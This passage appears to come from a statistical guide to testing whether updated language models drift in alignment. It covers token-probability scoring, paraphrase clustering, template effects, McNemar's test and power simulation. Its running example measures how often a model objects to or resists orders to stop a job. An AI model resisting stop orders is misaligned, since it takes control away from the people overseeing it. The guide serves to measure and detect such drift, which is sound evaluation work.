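Some tests can remove the sampling variance without repeated replies by reading the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which some providers make available. Suppose an item asks the model to answer A (stop the job) or B (object), and the model gives A a probability of 0.89. A single reply scores 1 or 0, so estimating the 0.89 would take many replies, but reading it directly takes one request. Miller recommends using this probability as the item's score wherever possible, which makes σ² zero and leaves only ω². In the running example, the test would then need 71 items and 142 requests, compared with 699 items and 1,398 replies when the model answers once.

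In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare models' answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 59 countries. For each question, they requested the 20 most likely first tokens, kept those that matched an answer letter, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. If a valid letter was missing from the 20, they estimated its share from the leftover probability. Repeated generation would have taken a lot of computation because each model had to answer for 2,420 demographic groups. The results agreed closely with those from written answers to the same questions.

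Reading the answer's probability directly works only when the first token is the answer. If the model reasons first, the probability of A depends on that reasoning, so a single measurement is still a random draw. Turning reasoning off avoids this but tests a different setting, and Kaplan's models drifted very differently with reasoning on and off. In open-ended answers, no single token shows whether the model accepted an order.

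Even with forced choices, the probability may not match what the model would write:

- *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) had models answer moral questions with yes or no followed by a sentence stating their judgment. After plainly worded questions, the two contradicted each other in 3.3% of clear replies. After negative questions (of the form "Isn't this wrong?"), they did so in 31.3%. An update that changed only how a model uses "yes" could therefore look like a change in values.
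- *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared models' written ratings of general statements with the average ratings implied by their probabilities. The correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. One model wrote its most probable rating for at least 95% of items, while another did so for as few as 58% on some questions. One reason is that a model may write a number in several tokens, and the most likely first token doesn't always begin the most likely number.

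The sampling variance may not be exactly zero either. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) sent the same request several times and found that the probabilities sometimes changed. In one case, the probability of a score of 3 was 90% the first time and 82% the next. A tester should therefore read the probabilities two or three times for some items and check them against a sample of full replies.

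For longer replies, *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses the probabilities at every token and a function that predicts the final score from an unfinished reply. At each step, the method takes the change in prediction caused by the token the model chose and replaces it with the average change over all the tokens it could have chosen. The estimate stays unbiased for any such function, and its variance falls if the predictions are good. For some quantities, such as the uncertainty of a model's text, the method was as precise as ordinary sampling with up to 17 times as many samples. The gain was smaller for yes-or-no properties of a whole text, which are more like a judge's verdict. For estimates of how often a detector would recognize a text's hidden watermark, the variance typically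 fell by 36%. With a similar reduction in a drift test, ten replies would give the same precision as about 16 without the method.

### Why lowering the temperature doesn't work

Temperature 0 also brings the sampling variance close to zero, but it can't replace token probabilities, because the reply shows only which answer is most likely and not how likely it is (0.89, for example).

Ning and colleagues tested whether reducing noise in a model's answers makes comparisons more precise. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison stayed about the same, at 2.38 points compared with 2.36. Most of the noise came from sources that the temperature of the final answer didn't affect.

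Temperature 0 can also bias the score. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions, from one third to 1, so the average score is 67%. At temperature 0, the model correctly answers every question where that chance was above 50% and misses the rest, which raises the score to 75%.

This rounding can hide a shift as well as exaggerate it. Suppose the items in the running example are forced choices, each with an aligned rate of 89% at the normal temperature. If a quarter of them fall to 69%, the true average falls by 5 points, and users will see the model object to stop orders noticeably more often. But the aligned answer is still the more likely one on every item, so at temperature 0 the measured drift is zero no matter how many items the battery has.

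## Paraphrases, shared prompts and clustered standard errors

Scores on paraphrases of the same item tend to move together, so a standard error that treats them as independent is too small. A tester can turn 30 items into 180 questions by wording each one six ways, and a language model can do the writing, as Llama 3.3 70B did for Kaplan. Suppose one item is a dilemma about stopping a half-finished job. If the later version of the model has begun to resist such orders, it will probably resist in most of the six wordings. If the tester had happened to pick a different dilemma, none of its six wordings would have shown the change.

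### What six paraphrases are worth

Each paraphrase is a probe that both versions of the model answer. The difference between their scores on a probe has variance s², and the differences on two paraphrases of the same item have correlation ρ.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. With m paraphrases there are m variances of s² and m(m − 1) pairs, each with a covariance of ρs². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the item's average:

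Var = (m × s² + m(m − 1) × ρs²) / m² = (s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the m probes of an item were independent, the variance of their mean would be s²/m. Correlation ρ between probes multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect. Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n but leaves the design effect unchanged.

With 30 items, six paraphrases each and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.4, or 3. The 180 probes are therefore worth about 60 independent ones, and the true standard error is 1.7 times the naive one. More paraphrases add little:

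| Paraphrases per item | Probes | Design effect | Worth this many independent probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 1.4 | 43 |
| 6 | 180 | 3.0 | 60 |
| 20 | 600 | 8.6 | 70 |
| No limit | – | – | 75 |

However many paraphrases each item has, the effective sample size cannot exceed n/ρ. The formula assumes that every item has the same number of paraphrases, m. When the number varies, *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) replaces m − 1 with m̄ − 1 + Var(m)/m̄, where m̄ is the average number of paraphrases per item. If half of the 30 items had 2 paraphrases and half had 10, the 180 probes would carry only about as much information as 44 independent ones.

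The correlation ρ is the share of the variance that paraphrases of an item have in common. In a paired comparison, this shared variance comes from drift that appears in every wording. Random variation in the replies lowers ρ. If wording makes no difference in the running example, one reply per probe from each version gives a ρ of 0.0225/0.2225, or 0.10, and a design effect of 1.5 for six paraphrases. With 20 replies per probe, most of the random variation averages out, so ρ rises to 0.69 and the design effect to 4.5. Kaplan's design effects of 0.9 to 3.0 compare the actual variance with the variance that independent single replies would give, so they don't apply to a test that averages replies before comparing wordings.

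A design effect calculated from one version's scores is also a poor guide to the design effect for paired differences. On the battery with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, one version's scores have a ρ of 0.41, because all the paraphrases of a hard item are hard. Pairing removes that shared difficulty, so the ρ of the differences is zero for an unchanged model.

To plan a test with paraphrases, the tester multiplies the required number of independent probes by the design effect. With one reply per probe, the running example needs 699 independent probes to detect a 5-point shift. With six paraphrases per item and a design effect of 1.5, it needs about 1,050 probes, or 176 items. A tester who ignored the correlation between paraphrases would stop at 117 items and have 63% power instead of 80%. Miller's more general method estimates clustered versions of ω² and the two sampling variances from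 earlier data, then uses them in the usual sample-size formula.

### The clustered standard error

After the test, the tester doesn't need to know ρ. Miller's standard error for paired differences takes the correlation from the data. With N probes in all, it is

SE = (1/N) × √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

d_ic is the difference between versions on paraphrase i of item c, and d̄ is the average difference over all N probes. The formula multiplies the two deviations from d̄ for each pair of paraphrases within an item, then adds up the products over all items.

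- When i and j are the same paraphrase, the product is a squared deviation. These terms alone would give the naive standard error.
- When i and j are different paraphrases of one item, the product is positive if both differences lie on the same side of the average. These terms make the standard error grow when paraphrases agree, and roughly cancel when they are unrelated.
- There are no products between different items, because the formula assumes that those are independent.

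The double sum over i and j equals the square of the item's summed deviations, which makes the calculation short enough to do by hand. In this invented example, six items have three paraphrases each, and each version answers every probe once:

| Item | Differences on the three paraphrases | Sum | Summed deviations from the average | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
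| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, −1, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | +1, 0, 0 | +1 | +2 | 4 |
| 6 | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | −2 | 4 |

The 18 differences add up to −6, so the measured drift is a fall of 33.3 points. The squared sums add up to 14, which gives a clustered standard error of √14/18, or 20.8 points. The 18 squared deviations add up to 6, which gives a naive standard error of √6/18, or 13.6 points. The naive 95% interval runs from a fall of 60 points to a fall of 7 and seems to establish drift. The clustered interval runs from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 7. Most of the apparent evidence came from two items that changed in all three wordings.

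When every item has the same number of paraphrases, the tester can get nearly the same answer more easily by averaging the differences within each item and applying the ordinary formula, s/√n, to the six averages. This gives a standard error of 22.8 points instead of 20.8, because s is calculated with a divisor of n − 1 rather than n. The larger figure is better for so few items.

A bootstrap estimates the clustered standard error by simulation. The tester draws six items at random with replacement from the original six, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn item keeps all its paraphrases and all its replies from both versions. The tester records the average difference and repeats the draw thousands of times. The standard deviation of the recorded averages is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval. For the table above, the standard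 error converges to 20.8 points, which matches the formula's result. Kaplan used 10,000 draws. Drawing single probes or replies instead of whole items would break up the clusters and give the naive standard error.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, since the formula is available. It is more useful when the result is more complicated, such as a ratio of two rates.

### How much clustering changes real error bars

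Miller compared naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests whose questions come in groups. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio of clustered to naive standard error.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Worth about this many independent questions |
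|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but contains much less independent information, because it has about 16 questions per passage, compared with about three for RACE-H, and its scores are more strongly correlated within a passage. Miller uses these figures to argue that the published intervals for the Llama 3 models on reading tests are probably too narrow.

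MGSM is the closest of the three to a battery of paraphrases, because translation also changes a question's words but keeps its meaning. Its ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28. However, all three ratios are for one model's score, and the correlation between paired differences is usually lower.

### Which items belong in one cluster

Whole items can form clusters, just as paraphrases do, if they share a scenario, an author or a published questionnaire. In the invented table, suppose items 1 and 6 are both set in a hospital, items 2 and 4 in a warehouse and items 3 and 5 in a bank. The summed deviations by scenario are −4, +2 and +2, their squares add up to 24, and the standard error rises from 20.8 to 27.2 points. The two items that changed are both set in the hospital, so they now count as one piece of evidence.

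A clustered standard error requires independence only between clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) explains that observations within a cluster can be correlated in any way. A tester who clusters by scenario therefore doesn't need to adjust further for items, paraphrases or repeated replies, provided each belongs to only one scenario.

When levels are nested like this, economists commonly try larger and larger clusters and stop once the standard error no longer grows much, according to lecture slides by Cameron and Miller (2025). MacKinnon (2021) does this more formally by testing each level against the next one up. In a drift test, choosing the level before looking at the result is safer, because a tester who tries several levels afterwards may be tempted to keep the one that makes the drift significant.

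The broadest level isn't always usable. A battery drawn from two questionnaires has only two clusters at that level, too few to estimate how much drift varies between questionnaires. The tester can report the drift on each questionnaire separately and limit the claim to situations like those the two cover. It is better to vary the battery when writing it. For the same number of replies, a hundred items spread over 50 scenarios and several authors provide more information than a hundred items about ten scenarios from one author.

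### What goes wrong with few clusters

With few clusters, the clustered standard error tends to be too small. The formula uses deviations from the sample's own average, which always add up to zero. If a tester puts the whole battery into one cluster, the standard error is therefore exactly zero, however noisy the data. With three clusters, it is still usually too low. Tests then raise too many false alarms, and confidence intervals miss the true drift too often.

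Cameron and Miller put the threshold for too few clusters at between 20 and 50, depending on the data, even when all clusters are the same size. A 30-item battery is within that range. In later slides, also titled *Cluster-Robust Inference*, Cameron and Miller (2022) warn that the problem can occur with many clusters too. MacKinnon (2025), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, says that no one can know how many clusters are enough, because other features of the data can matter a great deal. Very unequal cluster sizes are one concern in a drift test, for example if half the items share a scenario and each of the others has its own.

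The simplest correction multiplies the squared standard error by C/(C − 1), where C is the number of clusters. In the invented table, this raises the standard error from 20.8 points to 22.8. MacKinnon and colleagues favor two stronger methods. One is the jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the result changes. In simulations, it typically gives more reliable tests than the other standard formulas, though it can be too cautious. For a plain average over clusters of equal size, it also gives 22.8 points.

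They recommend the other method, the wild cluster bootstrap, in most cases. For an average difference, it can simulate the absence of drift by randomly choosing, for each item, whether to flip the signs of all its differences together. In the table, 24 of the 64 possible sign combinations give a total change at least as large as the one observed, so chance could easily have produced this result, although the naive analysis gave a probability of about 1.4%.

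### Why a template is different from a paraphrase

Paraphrases are nested in items, meaning each belongs to only one item. If a paraphrase's wording happens to trigger an unusual response from the later version, it affects only that item's score, and such effects average out as the tester adds items. A template is crossed with the items, so its quirks affect every score, and adding items doesn't average them out.

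Suppose the true drift varies between templates with a standard deviation of 2 points. With T templates, the minimum detectable effect can't fall below

2.8 × 2 / √T

which is 5.6 points with one template and 2.5 with five. The table adds the template's variance to the running example, with one reply per item from each version.

| Items | Detectable shift if templates didn't matter | With one template | With five templates |
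|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.2 points | 14.3 points | 13.4 points |
| 700 | 5.0 points | 7.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 5,000 | 1.9 points | 5.9 points | 3.1 points |
| No limit | 0 | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |

Variation between templates hardly matters with 100 items, but with 700 it determines whether the test can do what the company needs. The 2.5-point floor is also slightly too low, because a tester who has to estimate that variation from only five templates needs a multiplier larger than 2.8, which raises the floor to a little over 3 points.

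Using five templates doesn't require five times as many replies. The tester can divide the items among the templates at random, as long as each item has the same template for both model versions.

Even a tiny correlation can cause this problem. In the running example, two items in the same template would have a correlation of less than 0.002, but the design effect is about 10 because the template puts all 5,000 items in one cluster. Cameron and Miller describe a similar case from labor economics. In data on 18,946 workers in 49 states, the unexplained parts of earnings had a correlation of only 0.032 between workers in the same state. For a factor that was the same for everyone in a state, the correct standard error was still 3.7 times the usual one.

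If every item appears in every template, each score belongs to two clusters, one for its item and one for its template. The tester can add the squared standard errors clustered by item and by template, then subtract the one clustered by each combination of item and template, because the sum counts it twice. The alternative is a mixed model, but neither method works with only one template, which gives no information about how the drift would differ in another.

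### How much templates matter in practice

Evidence on the size of the template effect is mixed. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the instructions. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which did not ask for a letter answer and under which many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share of the average score's variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

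Those figures describe single models' scores, but a drift test depends on whether the two versions react differently to the template. Messing comes closer to measuring this in a reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which treats the harness, the software that sets an agent's instructions and tools, as a kind of prompt wording. Across 17 models and six harnesses, the effects of particular model-harness pairings on scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points for the difference between two models on one harness, and a floor of about 14 points. Two versions of one model probably react more alike than models from different companies, so the example's 2 points may be more realistic for a drift test, but nobody seems to have measured this.

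A company that always uses one template in its product can treat it as fixed. The floor then disappears, but the result applies only to that template. The result can still be misread, because an effect found with too narrow a set of materials may have more than one explanation, as Wells and Windschitl (1999) point out about experiments in social psychology. If the only template asks for reasons, a fall in the aligned rate could mean that the later version of the model accepts fewer orders to stop, or that it mentions more objections whenever someone asks for its reasons.

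### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists had this argument about words half a century ago. Imagine an experiment in which 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns slightly faster. If the analysis treats only the people as a sample, recruiting more of them will eventually make the difference significant. That result shows only that these 20 nouns are quicker to read than these 20 verbs, which may be because the nouns happen to be shorter.

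Clark (1973) named this mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers drew conclusions about language in general from statistics that treated the words they tested as the only ones of interest. A later summary on Clark's website, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, calls the resulting claims "often wildly exaggerated". Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* support this. In extreme cases, tests that treated either the people or the words as fixed produced at least ten times the intended rate of false alarms.

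In a drift test, collecting more replies to the same items does little to show whether a result generalizes to other items, just as recruiting more readers for the same words does little to show whether a reading effect generalizes to other words. Adding items built from a single template has a similar limitation, because the result may not hold for other templates.

Clark's remedy, a statistic called min F′, combines a test across people with a test across words, which amounts to adding their squared standard errors. Suppose a measured drift is 3 standard errors from zero when scores are clustered by item and 2 when they are clustered by template. Each result is significant alone, but the combined figure is 3 × 2 / √(3² + 2²), or 1.7, which is not. Forster and Dickinson found that the statistic is very conservative when one of the two sources varies little. One reason is that random variation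 in the individual scores enters both standard errors, so the sum counts it twice.

Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments*, applied the argument to planning by calculating power for five common designs in which a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli, such as words or pictures. When everyone sees the same stimuli, adding people usually doesn't bring power close to 100%, because power levels off at a maximum that depends on the stimuli and may be low. In the template example, with one template and an unlimited number of items, an analysis that allowed for the 2-point variation between templates would have about 71% power to detect a 5-point shift. For a 3-point shift, the maximum would be 32% with one template and about 92% with five.

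### When paraphrases are worth the effort

Paraphrasing an item usually improves precision less than adding a new item does, but slightly more than repeating the same wording. The advantage over repetition depends on how much the drift varies between wordings of one item. Suppose this variation accounts for a third of ω² in the running example (0.0075 of the 0.0225). The table compares four ways of using 600 replies from each version.

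| Items | Paraphrases per item | Replies per paraphrase | Detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 6 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 5.7 points |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 5.4 points |

A tester who plans to collect six replies per item may as well spread them over six paraphrases, if checking the paraphrases takes little effort. Writing 100 new items helps more than writing 500 paraphrases of the old ones.

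The stronger reason to use paraphrases is to find out whether a result depends on the wording, which matters when someone wants to act on individual items. If the later version rejects an order to stop in one wording, the cause could be a single word, such as "kill" instead of "stop". If it rejects the order in five of six wordings, the situation is the more likely cause. Paraphrases also matter for a claim about a fixed set of situations, because new items can't be added but the exact words are still arbitrary.

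Rewordings help only if they differ in ways that could affect the answer while keeping the question the same. Messing requires prompt variants to share the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, so a version that asks for a rating instead of a yes or no is a different test rather than a paraphrase. If one language model writes all the paraphrases, they may share its style. That style then works like a shared template, and adding more paraphrases from the same model won't average out its effect. Having several people or models write the paraphrases reduces this risk without requiring more replies.

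## Small batteries and scores near the top of the scale

The closed-form formula for the number of items assumes that the average difference between versions follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for a large number of independent scores, however the individual scores are distributed. The assumption can fail when the battery is small or when the model gives the aligned answer almost every time. If a model gives aligned replies to all 30 items in a battery, the scores don't vary, so the usual standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 30 replies can't establish that the model always gives the aligned answer. With 29 aligned replies, the interval runs from 90% to 103%, which is impossible for a percentage of replies.

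Measured drift has the same problem. If none of the 30 items changes between versions, the confidence interval for the drift has zero width. But even if the model had gone from always aligned to never aligned in one situation in ten, a random battery of 30 would include none of those situations about 4% of the time.

### How often standard intervals miss

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such intervals miss the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 tests for each rate with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how many intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained it only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. These intervals missed more often with fewer questions, and bootstrap intervals were also too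 narrow.

Clustered standard errors didn't solve the problem for small sets of grouped questions. In paired comparisons of two models, every non-Bayesian method fell well short when there were few questions. But the standard paired interval did about as well as the Bayesian one when the two models had the same true rate, and did worse as the rates moved apart. A small drift test may therefore raise roughly the right number of false alarms but give too narrow an interval for the size of a real drift.

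### Intervals that work with few items

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Wilson or a Bayesian interval for one version's aligned rate. The Wilson interval includes every true rate compatible with the observed rate, using a standard error calculated from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. For 30 aligned replies out of 30, it runs from 88.6% to 100%.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then after S aligned replies out of N the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. The added ones act like one imaginary aligned reply and one non-aligned reply. For 30 out of 30, the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 88.8% to 99.9%.

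A paired comparison has three unknowns: the two versions' rates of aligned replies and the correlation between their scores on the same item. The software draws 10,000 combinations of the three from the prior. It weights each combination by how well it predicts four counts: the number of items on which both versions gave an aligned reply, only the earlier did, only the later did, or neither did. The weighted combinations give an interval for the drift and the probability that the later version is less aligned. The calculation takes a fraction of a second.

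The usual objection to Bayesian methods is that the prior is arbitrary. The prior here treats the two versions' rates as unrelated, which implies an average difference of 33 points, far more than most updates would produce. In Bowyer and colleagues' checks on single models, an unsuitable prior made the intervals too wide, but this effect shrank fairly quickly as data accumulated. Their paired method also takes only one yes-or-no score per item, so a tester who averages several replies needs a different analysis.

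### How far this conflicts with Miller's advice

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem for any test with "a large number of questions". Bowyer and colleagues accept that these are usually sufficient when the theorem's assumptions hold, but they deliberately don't say how many questions that requires. Neither favors the bootstrap for a plain average.

They differ over which methods to use by default with tens of items or a few hundred. Some of Miller's examples are in this range, with 164 and 198 questions. At 100 items, the loss of 2.5 points of coverage is small compared with the effect of ignoring clusters or using only one template. It hardly matters for the company's plan of about 700 items. But if the company splits those items into 20 topics and reports each one separately, each topic is a battery of about 35 items and should be analyzed with the small-sample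 methods.

### McNemar's test

When each version gives one yes-or-no reply per item, McNemar's test is a simple way to check for drift that doesn't need a bell curve. Let b be the number of items that change from aligned to not aligned, and c the number that change the other way. If the average rate hasn't moved, each changed item is equally likely to have gone in either direction. The test checks whether the split between b and c is too uneven for a fair coin. It ignores items on which the versions agree, because they give no information about the direction of a change. Those items still affect the size of the drift, (c − b)/n, because they count toward n.

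In an earlier example, 5 of 100 items changed from aligned to not aligned and 1 changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. The bell-curve calculation gives about 10%, which overstates the evidence. The exact two-sided test cannot reach significance at the 5% level unless at least six items change.

Testers can choose between several versions of the test:

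- The exact version uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. It keeps false alarms below 5%, but often far below, which costs power.
- The original version compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution. It is more sensitive but can raise too many false alarms in small samples.
- A continuity correction replaces b − c with |b − c| − 1, which gives results close to the exact version. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this form to compare models on pairs of sentences.
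- The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. In the example it gives 12.5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that it performs well and describe it as a balance between the exact and chi-squared approaches.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used the exact test to check whether more efficient ways of running a model reduce its accuracy. One low-precision version of Llama 3.1 8B changed 2,283 of 25,282 scores, 1,241 from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by just 0.8 percentage points, but an excess of losses this large would occur by chance only about once in 60,000 tests. Another low-precision version changed almost as many scores (2,201), but they split 1,095 to 1,106, which showed no sign of a loss. The number of changed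 scores is therefore a poor measure of drift. Even rerunning the original model with the same command changed 1.3% of the scores.

All versions of the test assume independent items, so paraphrases don't count as separate items. When each item has several replies, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test on the average scores rather than converting each average back into a yes or no, which would throw away information.

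### A sample-size example

Kübler and colleagues show that the power depends on the size of the drift and on the share of items that change in either direction. Solving their formula for the number of items, with a two-sided test and 80% power, gives

n = 7.85 × (share of items that change) / δ²

In the running example, the earlier version's aligned rate is 89% and the later one's is 84%. The share of items that change from aligned to not aligned is 0.89 × 0.16, or 14.2%. The share that change the other way is 0.11 × 0.84, or 9.2%. In total 23.5% of items change, so the test needs

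n = 7.85 × 0.235 / 0.05² ≈ 740 items

About 174 of these would change, typically 105 in one direction and 68 or 69 in the other. The result is slightly higher than the earlier 699, mainly because that calculation rounded the later version's sampling variance down from 0.112 to 0.10. The free program G*Power does a similar calculation from the share of changed items (0.235) and the ratio of the two kinds of change (1.54), as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains.

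A fall of 5 points takes far more items to detect if the model often changes its answers by chance:

| Model | Aligned to not aligned | Not aligned to aligned | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very consistent, reverses on 1 item in 20 | 6% | 1% | 220 |
| Running example | 14.2% | 9.2% | 740 |
| Near 50% on every item | 27.5% | 22.5% | 1,570 |

A large set of inputs can reveal a small shift even with one reply per prompt. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on 2,500 loan applications, with one reply to each wording. Approval rates were 3.7 points higher for applicants from minority religions. The reported significance implies that only about 350 decisions changed. With that share of changes, 2,500 items would be enough to detect a shift of about 2 points in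 a single two-sided 5% test.

### Scores near the ceiling

An item that nearly always gets an aligned reply may be a poor detector of drift, depending on how drift works. One assumption is that an update shifts every item by the same amount in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of an aligned reply. A fall of 0.5 in log-odds multiplies the odds by 0.61. This lowers an aligned rate of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) to 92%, and a rate of 50% to 38%. The second drop is four times as large in percentage points, so it is easier to detect even though replies vary more near 50%.

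The other assumption is that the drift has a fixed size in points. Drift is then easier to detect near the top of the scale, because replies vary much less there. The table shows the results of the formula for McNemar's test under both assumptions, with the same starting rate on every item.

| Starting aligned rate | Effect of a 0.5 fall in log-odds | Items needed to detect it | Items needed for a 5-point fall |
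|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −3.0 points | 1,070 | 440 |
| 89% | −5.9 points | 540 | 740 |
| 75% | −10.5 points | 310 | 1,260 |
| 50% | −12.2 points | 260 | 1,570 |

Detecting a given shift in log-odds takes about a quarter as many replies with items at 50% as with items at 95%. The comparison reverses for a given drop in percentage points, where items at 95% need fewer than a third as many replies as items at 50%.

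The log-odds assumption suits a tester who wants early warning that the model's general disposition has moved, for instance after fine-tuning, and who can choose which items to write. Scores on mid-scale items will move first. The points assumption suits the company in the running example, which cares about 50 extra interventions per 1,000 stop orders. Its items should resemble real orders, and most real orders are easy. The company couldn't use a 12-point fall on hard dilemmas to predict how many more interventions to expect unless it also knew how drift on hard items relates to drift on easy ones. Testing a deliberately altered model on both kinds of item can show whether the log-odds assumption is roughly right for that kind of change.

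Mid-scale items have another drawback in a test of values. A model may be evenly split on an item, such as an order to stop a job that is keeping a patient alive, because the right answer is unclear. More refusals on such an item may not mean that the model's values have worsened.

Near the top of the scale, rises are even harder to detect than falls. Starting from 95%, an increase of 0.5 in log-odds adds only 1.9 points, and an item that already gets an aligned reply every time can't rise at all. Detecting changes in violations that occur in well under 1% of replies takes far larger samples. For example, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 independent replies from each version.

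### Power by simulation

When a formula's assumptions are doubtful, a tester can simulate the whole test on a computer and count how often it succeeds:

1. Draw the item baselines. Give each simulated item an aligned rate for the earlier version, based on the pilot study. In the running example, every item starts at 89%.
2. Apply a pattern of drift to get each item's aligned rate in the later version. An even drift lowers every item to 84%. A concentrated drift gives each item a one-in-ten chance of falling to 39% and leaves the others alone. The average fall is 5 points in both cases.
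3. Generate the replies by drawing K random yes-or-no scores per item from each version, using these rates.
4. Run the planned analysis on the simulated scores, exactly as in the real test, and record whether it declares drift.
5. Repeat all of this several thousand times and count the detections. The share of runs with a detection is the power.

With 1,000 runs, the estimated power has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Simulating a test with no drift is also worthwhile, because a faulty analysis will then produce too many false alarms.

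The table shows the power these steps give with only 30 items. The analysis uses an exact McNemar test when there is one reply per item and a paired t-test on item averages when there are 20. The t-test is the usual comparison with a slightly higher threshold, 2.05 standard errors for 30 items, to allow for uncertainty in the standard error.

| Replies per item from each version | Pattern of drift | Power from the closed formula | Power from simulation |
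|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | 9% | about 3% |
| 1 | Concentrated | 9% | about 3% |
| 20 | Even | 72% | about 69% |
| 20 | Concentrated | 33% | about 24% |

With one reply per item, the test has very little power. Only about seven items change in a typical run, and nearly all of them have to change in the same direction for the result to be significant. The exact test's false alarm rate is about 1% instead of the intended 5%, and switching to the mid-p version raises the power only to about 6%. The pattern of drift makes no difference because every item starts at the same rate, so the chance that a single reply changes depends only on the average rate in the later version.

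With 20 replies per item, power depends heavily on how drift is spread across items. Even drift affects every battery equally, and the formula is nearly right. When drift is concentrated, a battery of 30 contains three affected items on average, but 18% of batteries contain one or none. The test detects drift about 4% of the time with one affected item and 56% of the time with five. The formula overestimates power because it treats the standard error as constant, while each additional affected item increases both the measured fall and the standard error. With about 100 items, simulated power rises to slightly over 80%, in line with the formula.

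Simulation can also help a tester choose the analysis. Kübler and colleagues simulated a loss of accuracy spread over as many as 20 benchmarks and a loss confined to one. Pooling all the questions detected the spread-out loss most often. Testing the largest standardized drop on any one benchmark, with a threshold that allowed for having picked the largest, worked better for the confined loss. Fisher's method, which adds up the evidence from each benchmark, did reasonably well in both cases.

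The same idea could help with the 30-item test. With 20 replies from each version, an item that falls from 89% to 39% moves by more than three standard errors, so a test of the largest drop would often detect a concentrated drift that the average misses. The result would support the narrower claim that the model now answers at least one of these 30 items differently.

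## Planning repeated checks over time

A single comparison shows only whether a model had drifted by one date, and providers can change a model at any time. Models that keep learning from use would need even more frequent checks. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a model that can forget old skills as it learns could also forget its safety training. A company may therefore want to run its test battery every month. The usual formulas still apply to each check, but all the checks share one baseline, and each additional check increases the chance of at least one false alarm.

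### One baseline affects every comparison

Suppose the company in the running example asks a model 700 items once each when it adopts the model, then repeats them every month for a year. Chance variation in the replies gives the baseline a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the baseline comes out 2 points too high, the model will seem to be about 2 points below its baseline in each of the twelve checks. These results will look like independent evidence of a fall, although they all share the same baseline error.

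More baseline replies reduce this problem. The table uses the running example's variances, with one reply per item in each monthly check.

| Baseline replies per item | Correlation between two months' errors if the model hasn't changed | Shift detectable in one check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 0.09 | 3.9 points |
| No limit | 0 | 3.7 points |

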